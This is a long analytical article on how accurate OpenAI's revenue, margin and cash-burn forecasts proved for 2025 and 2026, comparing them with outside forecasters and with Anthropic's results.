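Sales and marketing grew faster than any other cost, from $1.11 billion to $5.73 billion. No known forecast for 2025 includes a figure for it, so nobody outside OpenAI and its investors can say whether it exceeded the plan. The summer 2025 forecast sets a loose upper limit. OpenAI expected to spend roughly $22 billion in cash, including at least $15.6 billion on inference and training, which left at most $6.4 billion for salaries, data, offices and marketing together.

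Before the accounts leaked, Sevilla and colleagues had noticed that The Information's reports implied two different figures for OpenAI's sales and marketing spending in 2024. The Information first reported $300 million for that year. It later reported $2 billion for the first half of 2025 and described this as nearly double the figure for all of 2024, which implies more than $1 billion for 2024. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that the later figures include inference for free users and the earlier one does not. The audited $1.11 billion confirms that there were two different measures.

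Stock compensation could explain some of the difference, because The Information's original figures for 2024 left it out. But it is unlikely to explain most of the rise in 2025, because total stock compensation grew by less than 50% that year while sales and marketing spending grew fivefold.

OpenAI's sales and marketing costs were 44% of revenue in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues give a range of 27% to 35% for established software companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, and note that younger companies may spend more. If OpenAI's figure includes all $3.9 billion of computing for free users, the rest came to only $1.8 billion, or 14% of revenue. That would be modest for a company that was hiring salespeople and had bought a Super Bowl advertisement.

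This explanation still has a problem, because Microsoft accounts for only $0.53 billion of sales and marketing. Other cloud companies would have had to supply at least $3.4 billion of the computing for free users, and it would be strange for OpenAI to serve paying users mostly from Microsoft's servers and free users almost entirely from someone else's. The most likely explanation is that sales and marketing includes a large part of this computing, but not all.

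The operating loss is the same whichever line includes the computing costs. Cost of revenue plus sales and marketing came to $13.23 billion, or 101% of revenue. OpenAI's 2025 revenue almost covered serving all its users and finding new ones, but left nothing for research or administration.

### Training, and the rest of research and development

By the summer of 2025, OpenAI expected to spend more than $9 billion on training that year, about $2 billion over budget. That expected overrun accounts for the whole increase in its cash burn forecast between early 2025 and the summer, which was about $1.5 billion. After subtracting $0.3 billion of extra revenue, the overrun would add about $1.7 billion to cash burn.

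The autumn 2024 forecasts put training costs close to $10 billion in 2026, according to Siegler, so the summer estimate had training spending running about a year ahead of schedule. OpenAI had expected training and inference to take 60% to 80% of its spending each year, excluding stock compensation. If training cost $9 billion in 2025, the two together took about 62%, which is still within that range.

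The audited research and development cost was $19.18 billion, more than twice the summer estimate of $9 billion for training, but the two are different measures. Research and development costs had already reached $6.7 billion by the end of June (Cyprus Mail, 2025). If the $9 billion had been a forecast for all research and development, OpenAI would have been expecting to cut that spending by about two-thirds in the second half of the year.

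Before the accounts leaked, Sevilla and colleagues estimated what OpenAI's research and development included in 2025:

| Component | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Computing for AI research and training | $8.3 billion |
| Staff, including pay in shares | $4.6 billion |
| Data, including human experts and practice environments for models | $1.0 billion |
| Networking and other computing costs | $0.6 billion |
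| Offices and administration | $0.4 billion |
| Total | About $15 billion |

The audited research and development figure was about $4 billion higher than the table's estimate. Computing explains a good part of the difference, since OpenAI's research and development expenses to Microsoft alone were $10.59 billion, at least $1.7 billion more than the table includes for computing from all suppliers. The estimate also leaves out the cost of buying other companies, part of which may count as research. It assigns 60% of staff pay to research, which could be too low because OpenAI's highest-paid employees are mostly researchers.

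OpenAI has not published a final figure for its 2025 training costs. If the $8.3 billion measures the same thing as the forecasts, training cost at least 8% less than the summer estimate but almost 20% more than the original budget. A saving on training would help explain why OpenAI's reported cash burn was about $8 billion, below its summer target of $8.5 billion, when the inference overrun should have pushed it above $10 billion. OpenAI must have paid out roughly $2.2 billion less than planned for other things, and lower training costs could account for $0.7 billion of that or a little more. The rest may be computing that OpenAI paid for with Microsoft's credits or had not yet paid for at the end of the year.

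## Were these forecasts good by an outside standard?

Assuming that OpenAI's revenue would grow as fast in 2025 as in 2024 would have given a more accurate forecast than the one OpenAI made in autumn 2024. *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch, puts OpenAI's revenue at $1 billion in 2023 and $3.7 billion in 2024. Another 3.7-fold rise would have brought it to about $13.7 billion in 2025. The audited result of $13.07 billion was 4.5% below that figure and 12.7% above OpenAI's own forecast. This estimate could have been made at the time, because OpenAI already expected 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion when it made its forecast.

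### How much credit does the simple rule deserve?

The rule calculates the growth factor by dividing 2024 revenue by 2023 revenue. The $1 billion figure for 2023 is a round number, and a slightly smaller one would give a much larger forecast.

| 2023 revenue | Growth in 2024 | Forecast for 2025 | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 billion | 4.6-fold | $17.1 billion | −24% |
| $0.95 billion | 3.9-fold | $14.4 billion | −9% |
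| $1.00 billion | 3.7-fold | $13.7 billion | −4.5% |
| $1.05 billion | 3.5-fold | $13.0 billion | +0.2% |
| $1.20 billion | 3.1-fold | $11.4 billion | +15% |

In dollars, the rule comes closer than OpenAI did only if 2023 revenue was between $0.94 billion and $1.18 billion. Revenue may well have been below that range. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $1 billion in August 2023, according to a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, *Will OpenAI reach $12B annualized revenue by end of 2025?*, and AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) gives $1.6 billion for that December. A year's revenue is the average of its twelve monthly annualised figures, and the first seven were below $1 billion.

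A forecaster in autumn 2024 could also have projected OpenAI's 2025 revenue by extending the recent growth in its monthly revenue, which was about $300 million in August 2024, or $3.6 billion annualised. Another option was to look at how fast other technology companies had grown. On FutureSearch's list of established companies, the fastest to go from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which took six years. Its revenue grew an average of 2.15-fold a year.

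| Rule | Forecast for 2025 | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 2024's growth factor | $13.7 billion | −4.5% |
| Extend annualised growth from August 2023 to August 2024 | $11.8 billion | +11% |
| Extend annualised growth since December 2023, starting from $1.6 billion | $11.1 billion | +18% |
| The same, starting from $2 billion | $8.0 billion | +63% |
| Grow as fast as ByteDance did | $8.0 billion | +64% |
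| Repeat 2024's dollar increase | $6.4 billion | +104% |
| OpenAI's autumn 2024 forecast | $11.6 billion | +12.7% |

Only two of the six rules did better than OpenAI, and one of those only barely. The third and fourth rows differ only in the estimate they use for annualised revenue at the end of 2023, which Epoch AI puts at $2 billion and AI Digest at $1.6 billion. The first row's success is weak evidence for its rule, because one rule in six could do well by chance and we would be picking it after seeing the result.

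The second row is more informative. Its figure is within 2% of OpenAI's own forecast of $11.6 billion, so the company forecast roughly what its latest year of growth implied. OpenAI's planners may have reached that number by adding up forecasts for each product, but an investor who already knew the monthly sales learned little from it.

The winning rule also fails in other cases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew at a rate of 13.8-fold a year between March and December 2023. Another year at that rate would have taken it from $2 billion to almost $28 billion by the end of 2024, but it reached only about $6 billion. For OpenAI and Anthropic combined, the rule would have given too low a forecast for 2025. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that their joint annualised revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, which left it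 at least a third higher than another tripling would have.

Extrapolating from past revenue worked very well over a shorter period. Epoch AI estimated that annualised revenue grew 3.2-fold a year from the end of 2023 to August 2025, when it was $13 billion, and concluded that OpenAI was on track to pass $20 billion by December. Extending that trend to the end of December gives $21.1 billion, against a reported $21.4 billion. OpenAI's summer 2025 forecast was about as accurate, but anyone could have extrapolated the trend from public data.

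### What did outsiders expect?

Outsiders mostly expected much less revenue than the AI companies later earned. The largest set of dated predictions comes from a survey that AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents predicted the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the outcome as $30.4 billion, of which OpenAI accounted for about 70%. Two much smaller groups answered the same question on the forecasting site Metaculus, one on a page opened in December 2024 (Metaculus, 2024) and the other in a February contest for Harvard's AI safety student team (Metaculus, 2025).

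| Forecasters | When | Number | Median forecast | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | 317 | $16 billion | +90% |
| Metaculus, public question | Opened December 2024 | 7 | $15.7 billion | +94% |
| Metaculus, Harvard group | February 2025 | 9 | $18.2 billion | +67% |

AI Digest's background notes told survey respondents that OpenAI expected $11.6 billion of revenue in 2025, and that its annualised revenue at the end of the year would therefore have to be higher. Growing steadily from $300 million a month in August 2024, OpenAI would have needed to reach about $19 billion annualised by December 2025 to earn $11.6 billion over the year. The median respondent expected $16 billion from all three companies combined. Most respondents therefore either distrusted OpenAI's forecast or did not work out what it implied, and they would have been more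 accurate if they had accepted it.

Epoch AI considered other explanations for the low forecasts. Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with revenue for the year, although of the 33 who explained their reasoning, nine clearly meant the annualised figure and only two clearly meant the full year. The survey also gave respondents an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, because the OpenAI part of that total dated from August. But even if the more optimistic respondents had applied their assumed threefold growth to the correct figure of $6.4 billion, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Actual growth was about 4.8-fold.

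They were also overconfident. Of the 111 respondents who gave a usable range that they thought 80% likely to contain the answer, only 58% were right, the worst score on any of the survey's seven numerical questions. The respondents expected fast AI progress, and three-quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI above 10%, so excessive scepticism about AI in general can't explain why they were so far off.

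FutureSearch came closer in May 2025, but it had several more months of data. It wrote that OpenAI's 2025 revenue would reach $10 billion if the company stayed on its trajectory. That is 24% below the actual figure. FutureSearch may have meant it more as a milestone than as a precise forecast, since its own estimates for March ($8 billion annualised, tripling every year) imply about $11.6 billion for 2025. Both numbers are lower than OpenAI's own forecast at the time, $12.7 billion, which FutureSearch quoted in the same article.

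FutureSearch, an outside forecaster, predicted revenue from agents better than OpenAI did. It called agents largely unproven, and in its median scenario their revenue reached an annualised $3.7 billion by mid-2027. OpenAI forecast in early 2025 that agents would bring in $3 billion that year, but soon cut the forecast to $1 billion.

FutureSearch was less accurate about margins. It had predicted that profit margins on running AI models would stay above 50% through 2025. In a later review, it judged itself half right, because the average margin across old and new models stayed above that level but the margin on the most advanced ones did not. OpenAI's adjusted margin of 33% was also well below it.

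OpenAI should predict its own sales better than outsiders can, because it sees each day's subscriptions and cancellations and decides its own prices and launch dates. Its total revenue forecasts seem to have been better than the available alternatives by about as much as you would expect from that inside information.

### How did Anthropic do?

Anthropic sells similar products, rents computing in the same market and was raising money from the same kind of investors. It also missed its margin target for 2025. In December it expected a gross margin of 40%, ten percentage points below its earlier goal, according to The Information. OpenAI's margin was 13 points below forecast.

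OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 was easier to predict than Anthropic's, but OpenAI missed by more. Anthropic's margin in 2024 was minus 94%, meaning that it spent $1.94 to deliver each dollar of sales. Its goal for 2025 required an improvement of 144 points, and it expected to achieve 134 of them, or 93%. That would bring its margin to 40%, though this figure was itself a forecast, made with a couple of weeks of the year left. OpenAI had planned a rise of only six points and reported a fall of seven, so it missed by 13 points to Anthropic's expected 10, even if the fall comes partly from how OpenAI counted free users in 2024.

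Anthropic's revenue was much harder to predict than OpenAI's. It was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, 12 times the 2024 figure, according to a Reuters report on the company's draft prospectus cited in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $100 million in September 2023 to about $0.9 billion at the end of 2024. Extrapolating that growth rate would have given $5.2 billion a year later, far below the roughly $8.6 billion implied by Epoch AI's total for the two companies.

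OpenAI's revenue forecasts were accurate partly because its business is easier to forecast than Anthropic's. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its large customers had no long-term contract, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). A single customer's decision could therefore change Anthropic's revenue by several percent. OpenAI had 15.5 million paying ChatGPT subscribers in January 2025, by FutureSearch's count, and the choices of millions of people average out.

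Anthropic and OpenAI had similar losses relative to revenue. Anthropic's operating loss was $8.06 billion, or about $1.75 for each dollar of revenue, compared with $1.60 at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, and took in about 63 cents in revenue for every dollar of that spending.

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) shows that ratio rising from 67 or 69 cents in the last quarter of 2025 (the article gives both) to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Sacra warns that it is not a gross margin, because it includes computing that does not serve customers. The ratio fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, and Sacra reports that Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. OpenAI gave investors much the same explanation for its own overrun in 2025, which suggests a weakness of the AI business as a whole and not just of OpenAI's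 planning.

### Who gains from a high forecast, and who from a low one?

Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in the autumn 2024 funding round. That was 42 times its expected revenue for 2024, but only 13.5 times its forecast for 2025. If investors had applied the second multiple, each extra $1 billion in the forecast would have added $13.5 billion to the company's value. Sensible investors would discount the forecast, but even one who believed only a quarter of the extra revenue would have paid noticeably more.

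A low forecast helps a company the next time it raises money, because having just beaten the forecast, it can ask investors for a higher price. OpenAI was seeking investment again within months.

The venture capital firm Thrive Capital had the right to invest more in OpenAI at the 2024 price if the company met a revenue goal. Thrive would have preferred an easy goal, but OpenAI's other owners had reason to prefer a hard one, because selling shares at the old price after the company had become more valuable would come at their expense. If the goal was anywhere near the $11.6 billion forecast, OpenAI met it comfortably.

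OpenAI's revenue forecasts show no sign of an attempt to inflate its valuation, since they were too low. Its cost forecasts were also too low, which could make a company look more valuable, but unexpectedly strong demand could explain both errors. Demand alone doesn't explain why OpenAI's margin fell short of a forecast that, unlike the revenue forecasts, was too optimistic. The need for money may have encouraged wishful thinking, or OpenAI may have made an honest mistake about server prices and free users. Anthropic's similar miss doesn't show which explanation is right, because Anthropic had the same incentive and the same suppliers.

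### The critics and the company

Zitron's best evidence is the operating loss, which more than doubled in 2025 even though revenue grew rapidly. But he had also argued repeatedly that OpenAI loses money on its typical customer, and the 2025 figures contradict that. Obsolete explains that growth hastens bankruptcy if each new customer brings in less than they cost, but if each one is profitable, enough growth can pay for even very large fixed costs such as training.

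According to Obsolete, Zitron responded that training costs should be included in gross margin. Obsolete calls this moving the goalposts and adds that it never described OpenAI as profitable or even sustainable. Obsolete is right about the accounting, but Zitron's economic point is stronger than his definition, because a company that has to train a new model every few months to keep its customers cannot treat training as a one-time cost.

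Sevilla and colleagues examined whether GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model from August to December 2025, earned back its development cost. They estimate that OpenAI earned about $6 billion in that period and had about $2 billion left after paying for inference. It had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. On those numbers, GPT-5 did not earn back that spending before its successor arrived. They add that some of the research will benefit later models, and that an unprofitable model can still attract customers and investors. Growth will therefore make OpenAI profitable only if revenue grows faster than the cost of staying competitive, and the 2025 accounts cannot prove that it will.

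Other critics object to the long-range forecasts themselves. Peers (2026), in *OpenAI, Forecasts and Guesses*, advised OpenAI to stop giving investors revenue forecasts that run as far as 2030. His column for The Information quotes the analyst and well-known sceptic Jim Chanos, who had suggested that February that the projections might be "just guesses". Peers's main example was advertising. OpenAI had begun testing adverts in ChatGPT only two months earlier, but forecast that they would bring in $102 billion a year by 2030, more than a third of its projected total revenue of $284 billion.

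OpenAI's case for its 2030 forecast rests on its actual sales. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* that the forecast reflects strong momentum in consumer and business subscriptions. The company's best evidence from 2025 is that revenue exceeded all three forecasts that investors are known to have seen. The growth it needs is also less outlandish than the total suggests, since going from $13 billion to $284 billion in five years takes growth of about 85% a year, and OpenAI grew by 253% in 2025.

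OpenAI has the stronger case on total sales for the year ahead, since guesses would not usually come within 13% of the result when sales were more than tripling. Peers and Chanos are more convincing about products that barely exist yet. When OpenAI cut its 2025 forecast for agents, ChatGPT subscriptions were growing fast enough to make up the $2 billion difference, but they would have to grow far more to make up a $102 billion shortfall.

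## Have the forecasts for 2026 and later held up?

OpenAI expects about $35 billion of revenue in 2026, $5 billion (17%) more than it forecast in February, and a cash burn of $45 billion, $20 billion (80%) more than it forecast. Revenue and burn in 2025 also exceeded the forecasts OpenAI made early that year, but by no more than 3% and 14% respectively.

The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the new burn figure. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) adds the revenue figure. Only one month of the year was left, so both figures are mostly actual results, though unaudited. The table compares them with the earlier forecasts for 2026, in billions of dollars. Cash spending is revenue plus burn, assuming all revenue was received as cash.

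| Forecast made | Revenue in 2026 | Cash burn in 2026 | Implied cash spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 25.6 | – | – |
| Early 2025 | About 29 | About 8 | 37 |
| Summer 2025 | 30 | 17 | 47 |
| February 2026 | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| December 2026 | 35 | 45 | 80 |

Between early 2025 and December 2026, expected revenue rose by about a fifth while expected cash spending more than doubled.

### How did 2026 revenue get past $30 billion?

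In the first half of 2026, it looked as if OpenAI might miss its forecast. The Wall Street Journal reported in April that the company had missed several monthly revenue targets early in the year, as Anthropic won business customers. OpenAI dismissed the report as clickbait but published no monthly figures that would have confirmed or refuted it.

The quarterly results partly support the Journal. OpenAI ended 2025 with revenue of about $1.78 billion a month. To reach $30 billion in 2026 at a steady growth rate, it had to grow by about 5% a month, which would have brought in $5.9 billion in the first quarter and $6.9 billion in the second. It took in $5.7 billion and $6.7 billion, about 3% less than this. If it had kept growing at 2025's pace of 11% a month, it would have taken in $6.6 billion in the first quarter. Growth had slowed sharply, but OpenAI had allowed for most of the slowdown in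 its February forecast.

At the end of June, OpenAI still needed $17.6 billion in revenue to meet its forecast for the year, 42% more than it had earned in the first half. If revenue had kept growing at 18% a quarter, it would have reached $29.6 billion for the year. Revenue then grew by almost half in a single quarter. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars, except in the last row.

| Measure | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
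|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 22.4 |
| Adjusted operating loss | 6.95 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 28.0 |
| Stock compensation | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| Operating loss | 9.3 | 12.3 | 13.5 | 35.1 |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $1.63 | $1.84 | $1.35 | $1.57 |

The revenue and adjusted losses for the second and third quarters come from the Journal's reporting, as summarised in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, also gives second-quarter revenue as $6.7 billion. The reported operating loss of $12.3 billion for the second quarter is consistent with the adjusted loss, because the gap between them would leave $2.2 billion for stock compensation, close to the first quarter's amount.

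News reports have given OpenAI's third-quarter loss as both $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion. The entire difference is stock compensation, which the Journal put at $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

Over the nine months, OpenAI lost $1.57 for each dollar of revenue, only slightly less than the $1.60 it lost in 2025. The third quarter was clearly better, but the second was worse than the 2025 average.

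After the third quarter, OpenAI needed only $7.6 billion more in revenue to reach $30 billion. At its November rate of about $4.2 billion a month, it passed that total before the end of the month. The new forecast of $35 billion implies fourth-quarter revenue of $12.6 billion, which is what OpenAI would take in if its sales did not grow after September.

Bloomberg attributes the jump to new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents. In early 2025, OpenAI expected strong demand for agents. That forecast may have been a year too early, although no one has published agent revenue for 2026.

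Most of the growth probably came from businesses. Brockman said OpenAI's enterprise business had doubled in the third quarter and now made up more than half of its revenue. If he meant quarterly revenue, enterprise sales rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion and accounted for three-quarters of the increase. A year earlier, an OpenAI executive had said consumers made up 70% of the business. Large customers can double or freeze their spending within weeks, so OpenAI's revenue has become harder to forecast, as Anthropic's already was.

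The definition of revenue also changed slightly around April, when OpenAI stopped receiving its share of Microsoft's sales to its own cloud customers. The February forecast presumably included a full year of that income, so OpenAI beat it by slightly more than the totals show. The amount is probably small, judging by the $303 million that Microsoft paid in 2025.

### The forecast of $70 billion by December

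In October OpenAI told prospective investors that its annualised revenue would reach at least $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026). Landymore cites a Journal report that the figure was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. OpenAI will almost certainly miss its target, because reaching it would take 40% growth in December alone.

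The 20% shortfall implies an internal target of $62.5 billion for November. The plan OpenAI had shown investors rose from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December, which at a constant monthly growth rate gives $62.6 billion at the end of November. So the internal target was very probably the same plan, rather than a more ambitious one meant to push staff.

The Journal's sources blamed the disappointing launch of the GPT-6.2 models and customers who had not increased their spending. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and mentioned new opportunities in cybersecurity, but did not dispute the $50 billion figure.

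Altman's correct forecast for the end of 2025, made about as far ahead, had only required OpenAI to keep growing at its existing pace. The October forecast followed the best quarter in a year and assumed growth of about 12% a month, below the third quarter's 19% but well above the 4% to 6% of the first half. OpenAI seems to have extrapolated from a burst of growth that was already ending.

A different $70 billion figure had caused confusion a few weeks earlier. In late September Axios reported that OpenAI's current annualised revenue was close to $70 billion, but in October the Financial Times put it near $50 billion. Accounts of the error differ. Reuters says that OpenAI had indicated the higher figure to investors at a separate event, and that the gap arose mainly from an attempt to match Anthropic's way of counting revenue. A source told CNN that the $70 billion figure did not come from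 OpenAI. The Information traces it to one investor's estimate, made after Friar said that annualised revenue had grown 70% since the end of June.

The reported quarterly revenue of $10 billion shows that $50 billion, not $70 billion, is the right annualized figure on OpenAI's own measure. If annualized revenue grew 70% to $50 billion, it was $29.4 billion at the end of June, and a steady rise would have brought in $9.7 billion over the quarter. The same percentage growth to $70 billion would have brought in almost $14 billion.

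### Burning cash as fast as it books losses

OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. To reach a total of $45 billion for the year, it would have to burn $41.3 billion over the other three quarters, or nearly $14 billion a quarter.

OpenAI burned 38 cents of cash for each dollar of operating loss in 2025 and 40 cents in the first quarter of 2026. If its fourth-quarter loss matches its third-quarter loss, its operating loss for 2026 will be about $48.6 billion, and it will burn 93 cents for each dollar of that loss. Over the last three quarters alone, it will burn slightly more than a dollar for each dollar of operating loss.

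About $9.7 billion of the year's operating loss would be stock compensation, which uses no cash, so OpenAI must be paying at least $6 billion for things other than the year's expenses. These likely include deposits on future computing, equipment and old bills, but neither The Information nor the Financial Times is known to have published a breakdown. Cash burn was low in 2025 partly because Microsoft's credits and unpaid invoices postponed some costs, and OpenAI may now be paying some of them.

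### Why are the later years so much further off?

The table uses December's figures as the 2026 result and compares each set of forecasts with what happened one and two years out. In the autumn 2024 row, spending means costs excluding stock compensation, based on the loss of up to $14 billion that OpenAI then expected for 2026. In the other rows, it means cash spending.

| Forecast made | Revenue error, 2025 | Revenue error, 2026 | Spending error, 2025 | Spending error, 2026 |
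|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | +12.7% | +37% | +33% to +40% | +87% |
| Early 2025 | +2.9% | +21% | +7% | +116% |
| Summer 2025 | +0.5% | +17% | −2% | +70% |
| February 2026 | – | +17% | – | +45% |

Every set of forecasts was less accurate for 2026 than for 2025, on both revenue and spending, partly because growth errors compound. In autumn 2024, OpenAI expected revenue to grow 3.1-fold in 2025 and 2.2-fold in 2026. It grew 3.5-fold and then 2.7-fold. The first error put 2025 revenue 12.7% above forecast. The second added another 21% on top of that higher base, which put 2026 revenue 37% above forecast.

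OpenAI's cash spending in 2026 was 45% above the February plan, and its revenue was 17% above. Because burn is the difference between the two, it was further from the plan in percentage terms, at 80% above.

A company can also revise its forecast for a distant year much more easily than its forecast for the next few months, for which it has already rented the servers and hired the staff. In summer 2025, for example, OpenAI raised its cash burn forecast for 2025 by about a fifth and roughly doubled the one for 2026. Reuters put the new total at $115 billion through 2029, and The Decoder put the increase at $80 billion, so the early 2025 total was about $35 billion. Subtracting 2025 and 2026 from each total shows that the forecast for 2027 to 2029 more than quadrupled, from about $20 billion to about $90 billion.

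In summer 2025, OpenAI expected to burn $35 billion in 2027. In February 2026 its forecast for that year was $57 billion, and it is now $40 billion. The summer 2025 forecast for 2028 was $47 billion according to The Decoder's table. Pritchard (2026) puts it at $45 billion in *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026* and points out that OpenAI is now burning in 2026 what it once planned to burn in 2028.

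The lower forecast for cash burn in 2027, $40 billion, depends on revenue tripling to $105 billion. Starting from $50 billion at the end of December, OpenAI's annualised revenue would have to grow by almost 12% a month and reach about $190 billion by the end of 2027. It grew by 11% a month in 2025, from a base of $6 billion, and by about 8% a month in the first eleven months of 2026. Together, these forecasts for revenue and burn imply cash spending of $145 billion. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and spending did not change, the burn would be $75 billion. OpenAI could cut spending in that case, though its computing contracts limit how much.

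An investor presentation from July 2026 projected that OpenAI would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. If that total still holds, the $85 billion now expected for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for the following three years, or about $64 billion a year. The fall in 2027 would then be temporary.

### More spending by choice, or a mistake?

A company's cash-burn forecast can rise because management decides to buy more computing or because it misjudged prices, usage or sales. The difference matters to investors because a company can reverse a spending decision but must still bear a cost it underestimated. A decision to spend more usually concerns future periods and comes with a bigger purchase plan, while a forecasting mistake appears as a higher cost per user or lower sales than planned.

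| Revision | Change | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025: burn in 2026 | $8 billion to $17 billion | Mostly choice |
| February 2026: burn in 2026 | $17 billion to $25 billion | Perhaps half mistake |
| July 2026: long-term computing plan | $600 billion to $856 billion | Choice |
| Autumn 2026: annualised revenue at year-end | $70 billion forecast, $50 billion in November | Mistake |
| December 2026: burn in 2026 | $25 billion to $45 billion | Unclear |

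In summer 2025 OpenAI expected almost the same revenue for 2026 as before, and it seems to have been forecasting a higher gross margin for 2025, so it evidently did not think serving customers had become more expensive. It was also already spending well over its training budget, and management decides how much to train.

By February 2026, OpenAI knew that its 2025 margin had been 33%, not the expected 46%. If it carried the whole 13-point shortfall over into 2026, that would account for $3.9 billion on $30 billion of revenue, about half of the $8 billion it added to the forecast. More of the increase was discretionary if OpenAI expected the margin to recover.

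Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI's July revision raised its planned computing bill by $256 billion from five months earlier, while its projected cash burn improved. If both computing totals cover the same years, OpenAI chose to buy 43% more computing and counted on much higher revenue to pay for it. It will take years to find out whether that revenue forecast was a mistake.

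December's increase of $20 billion is the largest for 2026 and the hardest to classify as a choice or a misjudgment. Weak sales cannot have caused it, because revenue was $5 billion above the February forecast. Extra demand explains little of it, because delivering another $5 billion of sales at a 33% margin costs about $3.4 billion. Price cuts were a choice and must have raised the cost of each dollar of revenue, but OpenAI may have misjudged how much more computing customers would use as a result.

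Timing could explain a lot of the rest, as OpenAI may have paid in 2026 for things it had planned to buy in 2027. Its combined burn forecast for the two years rose only from $82 billion to $85 billion between February and December. The higher revenue forecast for 2027 could also have kept that total nearly flat, even if no spending moved between years.

### Still no public prospectus

OpenAI had not published a prospectus by early December 2026, so nothing official confirms or restates the leaked 2025 figures. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Friar told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held. Growth did not hold, and the Financial Times has since reported that OpenAI is aiming to list in the first half of 2027.

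Until then it depends on private investors, who have become harder to persuade. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, relays the newspaper's report that in September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion for its latest round at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. It later lowered its target to up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had secured about $11 billion by the start of December. At the rate at which it forecasts burning cash in 2027, $11 billion would last a little over three months.

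A large company's US prospectus normally contains three years of audited income statements. If OpenAI goes public after closing its books for 2026, its prospectus will cover 2024, 2025 and 2026, and should show any restatement of the 2025 results.
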